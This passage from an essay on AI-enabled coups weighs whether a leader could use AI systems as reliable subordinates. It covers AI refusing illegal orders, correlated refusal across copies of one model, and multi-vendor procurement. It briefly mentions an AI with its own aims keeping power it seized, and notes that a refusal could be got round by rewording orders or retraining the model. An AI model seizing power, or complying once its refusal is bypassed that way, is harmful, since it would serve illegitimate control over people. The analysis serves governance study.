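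One reply is that the leader would have to trust the machines. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the report, pointed out that someone planning a coup could not easily use people to keep the AI under control, because most people would oppose the plan, and that an AI with aims of its own could keep the power it had seized. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms, because software has no feelings to bind it and does not fear punishment. This is a good reason for a leader to be nervous, but software does not need to feel loyal to carry out orders reliably. It also cannot be tempted by immunity, as Avalos and Knapp may have been.

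Another commenter suggested training AI systems to resist being used in this way, which would give them the subordinate's power to refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether military AI can allow the same kind of disobedience. Developers would have to decide which orders a system should refuse, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when laws and legitimate authorities conflict.

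Copies of one model would also be more likely than a group of people to act alike. Suppose each of 20 officers has a 10% chance of refusing an illegal order. If they decide independently, at least one will refuse 88% of the time. Twenty copies of the same model would probably all refuse or all obey, so the leader would face a refusal only about 10% of the time. But if the model did refuse, the leader would have no other staff unless he could reword the order or retrain the model, whereas Sheela could carry on without the people who objected. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. One company's systems might then refuse an order that another's obeyed.
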